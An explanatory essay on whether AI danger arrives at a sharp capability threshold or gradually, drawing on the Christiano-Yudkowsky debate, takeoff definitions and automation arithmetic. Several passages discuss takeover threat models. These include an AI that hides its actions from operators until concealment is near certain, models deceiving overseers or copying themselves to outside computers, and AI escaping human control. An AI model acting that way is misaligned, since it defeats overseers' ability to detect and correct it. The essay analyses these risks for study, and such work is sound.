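# Whether the danger from AI arrives at a sharp capability threshold or gradually

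## What it means for danger to arrive suddenly or gradually

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building AI systems that can do more of people's work with each new version. Many researchers think these systems could become dangerous on a very large scale, either because people use them to do harm or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Some expect the danger to begin when a system crosses a sharp threshold of ability, with little warning beforehand. Others expect it to build gradually as each system improves a little on the last.

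Whether danger arrives suddenly or gradually affects how people should prepare. Matthew Barnett argued in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that if each system is only slightly more capable than its predecessors, developers can deal with failures as they appear, partly by using older systems to monitor newer ones. If one system suddenly becomes exceptionally competent, its makers have to get its goals right the first time. But dealing with failures takes time, and even a gradual increase in capability can happen very quickly.

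### Four curves

Discussions of "AI progress" usually fail to distinguish four quantities that can change separately. Capability is what an AI system can do when well set up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Potential automation is the share of work existing AI could do if organisations fully adapted and adopted it. Deployment is the share of work AI actually does. Danger here means the chance that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, given the systems that exist at the time and what they can reach.

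In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set conditions for potential automation, meaning that AI "could readily automate" a task. Organisations would have to profit from reworking their routines around the AI and be able to finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for every person now doing the task. Because of that last condition, potential automation can trail capability. For example, a laboratory might have a model that could do an accountant's whole job but only enough chips to replace a small fraction of the world's accountants.

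Programming shows how gradual progress in capability can suddenly make a task possible to automate. Suppose that models make slightly fewer coding mistakes every month. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt to have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model. The tool produced a working interface, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that the researcher could not use it. Potential automation for that task was therefore zero, even though the AI had done much of the work. Once the errors are few enough to be worth fixing, the task becomes possible to automate, even if the model's latest improvement was no larger than usual. Across thousands of tasks with different tolerances for error, these sudden changes add up to a gradual increase in automation, unless many of the tasks depend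 on the same missing skill.

Deployment can jump without a similar jump in capability. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and thought that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he had tried some newer coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts. He is one person, and the tools had improved. But people tend to change tools when a new one becomes worth the trouble, and they copy their colleagues, so a small improvement can cause a large change in use. Conversely, a bank that forbids outside software may use no AI through years of improvement and then adopt it within weeks of lifting the ban.

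Danger need not rise and fall with any of the other three. Programming skill includes the ability to find flaws in other people's programs. To do lasting damage inside a power company's network, an attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move from machine to machine and avoid detection. A model that could do everything except avoid detection would probably be caught early and do little harm. A slightly better model might do great harm, even though the two would score almost the same on a general programming test. Danger can rise without wider deployment, because a model used only inside the company that trained it may have access to that company's computers. It can also fall as capability rises, if defenders use the same skill to fix the flaws first.

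### Steps, breaks and takeoffs

A step change, which much of the literature calls a discontinuity, is a jump well above the previous trend. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts proposed measuring its size by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. Barnett quotes her definition in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), including her remark that extending the old trend takes judgement.

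Judging how sudden a jump is depends partly on how one reads the earlier trend. For example, a test score might go 6, 8, 10 over three years and then reach 20 in the fourth. Someone who sees the earlier scores as a straight line, rising two points a year, will count the ten-point gain as five years of progress in one. Someone who sees compound growth of about 29% a year will count it as a little under three. Both readings fit the first three scores reasonably well.

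A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no single jump. It can matter more than a jump. Two scores might start level, each rising by two points a year. If one jumps by ten points and then resumes its old pace, while the other speeds up to six points a year, the second will overtake the first after two and a half years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to far exceeding human abilities. Writers agree on this definition but measure takeoff in incompatible ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time it takes to get from a system of roughly human level to one vastly more intelligent than humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend),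 used economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of around 3% a year, a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth averaging 19% a year. Davidson counted the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

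These definitions can classify the same events differently. If AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in three years, that would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but it could be fast by Christiano's if regulation and a shortage of factories held the economy back until the final year.

Whether a rise looks sharp also depends on how often one checks. In 2014, image-generating programs called GANs produced crude black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they were producing nearly photographic ones. Barnett writes in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* that each paper along the way made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and that no project leapt far ahead. The progress would have looked gradual to someone who read every paper but sudden to someone who checked only in 2014 and 2018. The same is true of economic history over longer periods,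 since a forecaster who extended the progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the industrial revolution.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the interval. In a 2026 essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed measuring the share of a sector's output that would vanish if everyone in it stopped working. For farming, that share has been 100% since the year 1000, because ploughs and combine harvesters both need people to operate them. Output per farm worker has improved over those centuries, but Cotra's measure would not change until machines could grow something unaided.

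She describes a version of this for AI itself in a separate essay for Planned Obsolescence. In the essay's fast scenario, AI systems' thinking ability grows quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Physical technology (batteries, materials, spacecraft) advances at close to its old pace for much of that time, then makes centuries of progress within months. People outside the AI companies would mostly notice the physical technology, so the change would feel sudden to them.

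### Why gradual does not mean slow

A path is continuous if each point on it lies close to the one before, however steep the path is. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed Davidson's report and compared such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Davidson's results show that a government could be certain progress would be smooth and still not know whether it had a decade to respond or less than a year. His model assumes that capability rises continuously with research effort, which rules out sudden leaps of insight. He ran it many times with different guesses for its inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% potential automation was about three years, but the transition took under ten months in the fastest tenth of runs and more than twelve years in the slowest tenth.

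A smooth takeoff might even finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. The reason, according to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, is that on a smooth path moderately good AI is already helping to build the next AI, while a sharp takeoff tends to mean that AI contributed little to AI research until near the end. This argument assumes that the research is equally hard in both cases, which would be false if a sudden breakthrough made the remaining work much easier.

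Gradual progress can also leave power unevenly spread. Barnett gives the example of rifles, which became more accurate decade by decade, without any surprising leap that he could find. States rich enough to manufacture rifles still had a large advantage over those that could not, and western European countries used the technology of the industrial revolution to conquer much of the world.

### Full and near-complete automation

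Much of the argument depends on two milestones that sound almost the same. Full automation of a field means that AI can do all of its work, so removing the people would make little or no difference. A near-complete automating system can do almost all the tasks that people do for pay, or almost all of those in one field, but people must still do the rest.

The choice of where to draw the line is partly arbitrary. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of progress would slow by less than 25%. She concedes that she could have picked another number, and notes that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast.

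Her essay therefore distinguishes three stages of automation. At "adequacy", AI working alone can make some progress in a field, however badly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the people have become a hindrance, as a human partner now is to a chess computer. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and perhaps already past it, and that parity would follow a couple of years later and supremacy within one more year. She adds that adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just do the work.

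The near-complete stage matters for risk because it may bring the acceleration. Cotra expects that at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers, up from thousands now. But the process would still need some human work, so people could in principle slow it by stopping that work, which they could no longer do under full automation.

A more demanding milestone, relevant to extinction in particular, is the "self-sufficient" AI population that Cotra described in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Such a population could keep its power stations and chip factories running, and go on copying itself, if every human died. AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, since an AI that could run a power station can't help sustain the others until someone gives it robots and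 a power station to run.

Danger could start before any of these dates. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and hold control while still relying on people for physical work. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expected weaker milestones to be more directly relevant to policy. Davidson wrote that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely also disempower humanity permanently, which leaves open the possibility that it could do so earlier.

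Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people have in mind when they give a date for powerful AI, including the creation of a system with some particular ability, AI taking over AI research, visible effects on the physical world, an open takeover, and everyone's death. Another is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He doubts that this point will fall at one identifiable moment, but it could come well before anything that looks like a disaster.

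### Where the dispute came from

The modern argument began in late 2008 with a long exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky held that an AI which became good enough at improving itself would use each improvement to make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that its ability would rise very quickly, or "foom". Hanson summarised this as one AI growing in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He estimated this growth at about sixty doublings and thought it was far more than most specialists would believe possible. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work before the critical point, and that his argument would hold just as well if the rise took two years instead of a week. When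 Hanson said that two years might give the world time to find the AI and destroy it, Yudkowsky replied that past projects had kept secrets for that long.

Hanson thought AI might bring an economy that doubled in months. He mainly objected to the idea of a single project getting far ahead of everyone else, so "fast or slow" was already a poor label for the disagreement.

The question shifted after Christiano published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018. It revived some of Hanson's arguments and made Christiano the leading gradualist, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky both expected extremely rapid progress once AI could match human researchers, but they disagreed about the years before that. Christiano thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world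 by then, because people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a thing earlier. Yudkowsky's side expected life to look fairly ordinary until close to the end. By November 2026, Mowshowitz reports, Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause.

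## The arguments for a sharp threshold and for a gradual approach

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, and the two then argued for about two hours in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains most of the arguments on both sides. Neither denied that AI designs improve in small steps, but they disagreed about whether those steps lead to small steps in what AI can do to the world. Christiano thinks they usually do, while Yudkowsky thinks history is full of cases where small steps in design did not have small effects.

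### The short distance from apes to people

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is our own species. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page that accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts and differ mainly in size, with the human brain three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have flown to the Moon and no other ape has come close to doing so.

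The argument is that small changes to an ape's brain produced a creature that can do vastly more, and AI developers also make small changes to a thinking system, so one of their changes might have a similarly large effect. Yudkowsky adds that evolution favoured ancestors who could chip hand axes and outwit one another, but the resulting brains were also capable of nuclear engineering. Natural selection can't have added many new genes in so short a time, so he infers that some fairly small addition to an ape's mind opens up a great many fields at once.

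No one could have predicted from brain size alone when human intelligence would emerge. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but had little effect. By his estimate, the path from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though he calls the comparison very forced.

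Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees rather than for usefulness, and a talent for technology contributed little to their survival. When selection neglects an ability for a long time, a small change can later bring a large gain. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales would leap as soon as it hired one. A company that cared about profit would have hired one years before. AI companies care a great deal about making their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to make such gains early.

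AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives two more reasons for doubt. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind.) First, humans may not have been much better than earlier apes at the things evolution did select for. Second, human success may owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual brainpower. If so, the leap depended on something AI systems already have, since they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their page that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so neither has to be a threshold for it.

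Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that however evolution found the human mind, such minds are possible, and a small change to an ape leads to one. This seems right, but it shows only that a leap can happen. He needs to show that one will happen even when thousands of well-paid people are looking for every small gain.

Christiano's reply can also be used against the gradual view, however. He wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI companies optimise for usefulness, not for a model's ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself to outside computers. By his reasoning, those abilities could rise abruptly while usefulness rises smoothly, and they may matter more to the danger than usefulness does.

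Parts of the argument from human evolution can be researched. AI Impacts would find the argument stronger if individual humans proved radically better than apes on particular mental measures, and if this explained human success better than the sharing of inventions does.

### A missing piece

Some abilities need several parts and do little until all of them work. If AI systems already have most of the parts of general intelligence, adding the last one could produce a leap in capability. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and continuous learning as possible gaps. They add that there could be a dozen such gaps, and that the company that fills the last one might pull far ahead of the others.

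A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a job has five stages, and an AI gets through four of them 95% of the time but the fifth only 5% of the time. It will finish the whole job in about 4% of attempts. If its success rate at the fifth stage rises to 95%, it will finish the job in about 77% of attempts. But this change will be sudden only if the AI gets better at the fifth stage suddenly. If that improvement takes five years, success at the whole job will take five years to rise too.

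Yudkowsky thinks AI might cross a sharp threshold, because some inventions have arrived suddenly. He argued that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, contained only a small amount of new technology but still broke the trend in Go-playing. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists by combining many ideas scattered around the field. He also sketched how general intelligence might emerge from a combination of abilities. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and several kinds of memory, and humans add reflection. Once a machine had all of these, its makers could enlarge it a hundredfold with more chips and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster.

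Christiano doubted that any indispensable ingredient would arrive late. He argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general systems will be poor. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but thought it did little to settle the question. He argued that a company excited by a poor general system could give it a hundred times more computing power, and that Christiano's argument did not show that the next stage would take years. The system might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code.

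AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence is one simple idea which somebody will discover more or less all at once. The group finds this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things before and large jumps in progress have been rare. It would change its mind if intelligence looked unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions tended to cause large jumps.

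These claims would be hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands what carried humans over their threshold, so nobody can tell how near a present-day system is to one. In the chat, Christiano asked whether the curves that track a model's errors as it grows would look distinctive near the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might begin by doing well on tasks that few people were then studying, without a big jump on existing tasks. That answer means no ordinary-looking curve could be evidence against his view.

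### Feedback with a critical point

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Adding uranium to a pile raises this factor smoothly, but the outcome changes sharply when the factor passes one. A pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons and a factor of 0.999 will almost certainly have none left after 10,000 generations, while a pile with a factor of 1.001 will have about 22 million.

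Yudkowsky argues that AI that improves AI could behave in the same way. If each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies away unless people keep it going, but if each leads to slightly more than one, the process grows on its own. A modest change in design could move a system from the first case to the second.

Christiano answered that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. The arithmetic of the reactor partly supports him. Below the critical point, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 10 neutrons in total at a factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Similarly, if every improvement made by people at a company led to half an improvement by AI, then a quarter, and so on, the company would progress twice as fast as it would without AI. At a factor of 0.9, it would progress ten times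 as fast. Anyone measuring research speed would therefore see a large effect before the critical point.

That warning might still be short. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage could come a month before the great one, or even an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI, which is very short by the standards of evolution. Christiano imagined the speed of research doubling over about a year, then in six months, then in three. He thought AI would presumably overtake human researchers once it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this should happen only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds. But if the doubling times kept halving, all the doublings would fit within two years, and the first would take up half of that time.

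Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. An AI that can keep improving itself at all is already past the critical point in some sense. Its progress could still slow down, because the easiest discoveries run out first. Each discovery makes the AI slightly better at research but leaves harder problems behind, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. The group would want quantitative models that predict very fast growth before expecting this one to be an exception.

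The feedback argument is easier to investigate than the missing-piece argument, since companies can measure how much faster they work with AI. Christiano also allowed that feedback could cause a sudden takeoff if people at first could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research and then began to, because years of neglected gains could arrive together.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross some thresholds, but their conclusion that superintelligent AI would kill everyone requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. "It doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly," they write. They treat thresholds as a reason to act early, as with bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible in a dish and then cover it within hours. Refuting every threshold argument would therefore show that people may get more warning, but not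 that the resulting AI systems would be safe.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's main argument starts from the premise that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone will be able to build one that is slightly worse. Almost everyone accepts this premise. He adds that the slightly worse system will be nearly as useful, and that people will build and use it because it is profitable. He concludes that AI will have transformed the world before the extremely capable system arrives.

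He also made this argument in financial terms. If it makes sense to raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it almost certainly made sense to raise half as much, train an AI that could radically transform the world, and collect the profits. In the chat he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another system could do it in a month, and the explosion would have started then.

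Yudkowsky disputed the inference that something "slightly worse" must be "nearly as useful". He argued that a forerunner can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. Physicists in Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile only about an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody released a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He argued that people can always find a precursor in hindsight, even if it did nothing important at the time.

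These examples vary in strength. Bitcoin and Amazon, another of his cases, grew in markets where users gather in one place, so a rival that was nearly as good could have very few customers without its technology being nearly useless. The Flyer is a better example, since a machine that almost flies is no use for travel. But people who wanted to travel had trains and ships, and the first aeroplanes did not replace them.

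AI Impacts makes a similar point about inventions that begin well above zero on some measure. The first aeroplane was about forty feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width from near zero, but few people care about the width of flying machines. When a measure is important, people have usually already made progress on some broader version of it by other means. An AI that suddenly revolutionised the economy would produce a jump in something people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

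The group uses this reasoning against another common worry, that a company could run vast numbers of copies of a new AI as soon as it had trained one. Software companies can already copy a new audio player onto millions of machines, but this changes little because each copy replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can enlarge a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

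Yudkowsky's example of concealment is harder for Christiano to answer. An AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it is doing will probably do nothing, because it does not want to get caught. If its ability improves slightly, so that it is very certain of hiding everything, it has every reason to act, and its behaviour changes completely. Slightly worse concealment is worth almost nothing to the AI, because a single detected attempt could end its chances.

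The premise that worse versions are nearly as useful looks reasonable for products but much weaker for conflict. Researchers can test it for products by checking whether small gains in quality bring large gains in use or revenue. The absence of small incidents is poor evidence against concealment because, if Yudkowsky is right, a system biding its time would look much like a harmless one.

### People fill the gaps

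In another conversation with Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different reason to expect gradual effects. He said that at every stage, people will do whatever AI can't. When AI learns one more task, it takes over work people were already doing, and the whole process becomes somewhat faster. He therefore expected few thresholds in AI's impact on the world. Ngo thought this also explained why culture was such a sharp threshold for humans. They had no other intelligent species to learn it from, and would have developed more gradually if they had.

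Christiano described total output as the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, with AI's part growing faster. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research a year, and AI contributes one unit and doubles its contribution every year. Growth in the total will be 1% in the first year, then 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39%. AI's contribution grows at a constant rate and the total never jumps, but someone watching only the total would see very little growth for several years and then a great deal.

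AI Impacts uses the same idea to answer an argument about uneven skills. The argument is that an AI must be at least adequate at every part of a job to replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for every road might be superb at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that developers rarely need to replace the whole person at once. They can give a human driver a bicycle detector first, even if the combination is less efficient than a fully automatic car.

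Yudkowsky accepted much of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He said this was roughly why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy before it could bypass human economies entirely. In his view, businesses will combine people with the one thing AI does well, take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious, and then a system will arrive that does not need the people.

His reply shows that Ngo's argument depends on people continuing to take part. People will readily fill the gaps in the abilities of an AI that works for them, but not knowingly for one that is trying to disempower them. That AI would have to deceive or pay them, or wait until it could manage alone. People can therefore make the economic effects gradual by filling gaps, yet the danger could still change sharply once AI no longer needs their help. People can also be a weak link that limits the output of the whole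 process, to a degree that depends on the share of tasks left to them.

Ngo's second argument was that the least and most gifted people have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if the limits of AI fell between them. He therefore doubted that AI would become better at research than a person of low ability and then stall before it could compete with scientists. Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of the time would reach their limits below the bottom of the human range, unless they also produced much more general intelligence. He thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run companies but were still not very good at science.

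By July 2025 language models had won gold medals in a mathematics competition for the world's best school students. Either those methods reached much further than Yudkowsky suspected, or the models have a good deal of general intelligence. If they do, general intelligence at that level did not bring the rapid end he feared. He could still say that the decisive ingredient is something deeper, but that is again a missing piece with no clear test.

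### Competition and secrets

Christiano expects large, easy gains mainly where few people have looked for them. He argued that AlphaGo's success seemed sudden because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers, and that even so the jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress. He expects companies to have spent enormous sums on every promising approach by the time AI becomes extremely capable, so a newcomer will have trouble finding a tenfold gain that everyone else has missed.

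In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and on computer hardware research at around $100 billion. He expected spending to reach something more like trillions before the end. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year, because researchers might then find many neglected gains at once.

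Yudkowsky replied that a field can attract heavy investment while the work that matters most gets little of it. Companies had invested billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was building a system like it. Nobody could have predicted where the first aeroplane would come from by looking at total spending on transport. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", things that people could find out but have not yet. He thought Christiano was describing a world without secrets, where everyone knows which path leads to powerful AI and is already investing in it.

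Christiano's premise requires less than that. If several companies are trying many approaches, a secret may give one of them a lead of months rather than years. Outsiders can also test the premise by looking at how far apart the leading companies are and how long each lead lasts. The two men discussed one such case, Nvidia, which by Christiano's estimate was selling AI chips for roughly ten times what they cost to make. He expected competitors to erode that markup, and admitted that betting this way had so far earned him less than holding Nvidia would have. Over the previous year, his holdings in other chip companies had risen 50%, while Nvidia had risen 70%. He had also expected Google to compete harder with Nvidia than it did. A year of share prices proves little, but leads can evidently last longer than he thought, even when everyone can see the profits.

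### The doubling test

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He meant the definition to turn the dispute into something people could check. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the definition, since it also falls within a four-year period in which output doubles.

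In 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69% probability that he would be right, about four points lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky, according to Astral Codex Ten. As of December 2026, neither kind of doubling had occurred, so the test was still unresolved.

The test is becoming harder to pass if powerful AI is coming soon. After two years of 3% growth, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. To complete one by the end of 2029, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for three years. A takeover on the schedule that Christiano was warning of in November 2026 would come before any four-year doubling could finish.

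Yudkowsky had expected the test to fail for this sort of reason. His central forecast in 2021 was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He thought regulation and habit would keep earlier systems from showing their full effect. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time went on getting permission to use it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would barely change when patients received it. Better robots would not let builders put up houses where the law forbids them. But an AI that had escaped human control would ignore these legal limits.

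Some participants in the old dispute now take a similar view without sharing his certainty about the outcome. They note that AI's abilities have grown much faster than the economic value it produces, and they expect the gap to widen once AI does most AI research. AI might then become extremely powerful while world output still looks ordinary. In 2018 Christiano made the broader claim that this would not happen, because incredibly powerful AI would "emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". If it does happen, he will have been wrong about how much warning people get from the economy, even if each model was only slightly better than the last.

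The test's main weakness as evidence about thresholds is that it measures output, which depends on deployment. It can fail either because adoption is slow or because capability rises sharply. The result also depends on how statisticians add up output, which can hide large differences in AI's effect on prices. Suppose AI made half of everything people buy ten times cheaper and left the other half alone. The same basket of goods would cost 55% as much as before. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost about 50% as much.

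Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, compared with the 3% or 4% that was then normal. Yudkowsky said his view did not rule this out, but if the growth clearly came from AI, he would accept that events sounded much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

### Looking for predictions that differ

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything else to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted nothing in particular before the extraordinary events at the end, yet claimed that developments such as AlphaGo had proved him right. Yudkowsky thought many different histories could satisfy Christiano's premises without leading to his conclusion.

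Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement, about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own forecast as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff. This implies that he thought a gold was a little over twice as likely if takeoff would be sudden as if it would be gradual.

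Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed the result. But Christiano had explained in advance why the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous. There was almost no earlier trend to extend, and companies had invested little in theorem-proving, which had little economic importance. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

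Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people learned little from the models' medals about how far AI had advanced. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The medals would have surprised someone who had looked only at forecasts from 2021 much more than someone who had followed the models month by month.

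Gradualists have also proposed using revenue to test the two views. Suppose that believers in a sudden takeoff expect it to begin when general AI systems earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. By one rough estimate, revenue reached about $1 billion around 2023. The first two steps, which held a third of the probability, had then passed without a sudden takeoff, so the odds should have shifted towards a gradual one by a factor of 1.5. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a sudden takeoff, the factor becomes three.

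Defenders of a sudden takeoff reply that they never made such a forecast. If today's systems lack whatever would make a later kind dangerous, their sales are not evidence about takeoff. This is a fair objection to the sales figures, but their view still implies some predictions. Anyone who expects the world to look fairly ordinary until a new kind of AI appears must also expect that the present kind won't transform it. That becomes harder to believe with each year in which these systems take on more of the economy.

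The prediction of a sudden takeoff is hard to confirm early, because there may be no decisive evidence for it until the takeoff begins. When Yudkowsky asked what might count in his favour before then, Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a discontinuous jump in some area people already cared about.

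## Why the last step to full automation may be small

AI could have sudden effects even if its abilities improve gradually. While people still do part of a job, they limit how much the machines doing the rest can accomplish. Automating one more task may therefore have little effect if people still have plenty to do, but an enormous effect if it was the last task left to them.

### The last tenth of the work

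Suppose a job takes someone 100 hours, and AI learns to do half of it 100 times faster. The AI finishes its half in 30 minutes, but the person still needs 50 hours for the other half, so the whole job takes 50.5 hours. The uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it, is about two. If AI does a share f of the working time k times faster than people, the uplift is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

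Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

| Share of the work AI does | Hours for the job, if AI is 100 times faster | Uplift, if AI is 100 times faster | Uplift, if AI is 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 30.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 20.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
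| 90% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 5.0 |

With the faster AI, every extra tenth of the work saves the same 9.9 hours. That changes the pace only a little when the work takes 50.5 hours, but makes it about eleven times faster when the work takes 10.9. If AI took over another tenth each year, its abilities would grow steadily, but most of the effect on output would come in the last year. There would still be some warning, because the uplift would reach about 17 halfway through that year and 50 about five weeks before the end.

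The final jump is large only where AI is much faster than people. If AI is five times faster, automating the last tenth of the work raises the uplift from 3.6 to 5, which is too small an increase to call a step change. Writing software may be closer to the 100-times case, but building a house is not, because concrete takes just as long to set when a machine pours it.

AI's output without human help changes even more abruptly. If a job needs all of its parts, an AI that can do 99% of it can't finish the job alone. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that if giant teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers at AI companies, the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Once AI reaches the stage she calls adequacy, its output without human help may be small at first.

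### How widely the difficulty of tasks varies

How quickly AI gets through the tasks depends on how much they differ in difficulty. Suppose AI's ability rises by one unit a year, and it can do any task whose difficulty is below its ability. Suppose also that difficulty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, so that about two thirds of tasks lie within s units of the average. AI will be able to do 10% of tasks when its ability is 1.28s below the average difficulty, and 90% when it is 1.28s above. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2.56s years.

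That is 7.7 years if s is 3, and 1.3 years if s is 0.5. Ability grows at the same steady pace in both cases, so someone who measured only ability could not tell which to expect. They would also need to know how many years of AI progress separate an ordinary task from a hard one, and trials of AI on real work give some evidence about that.

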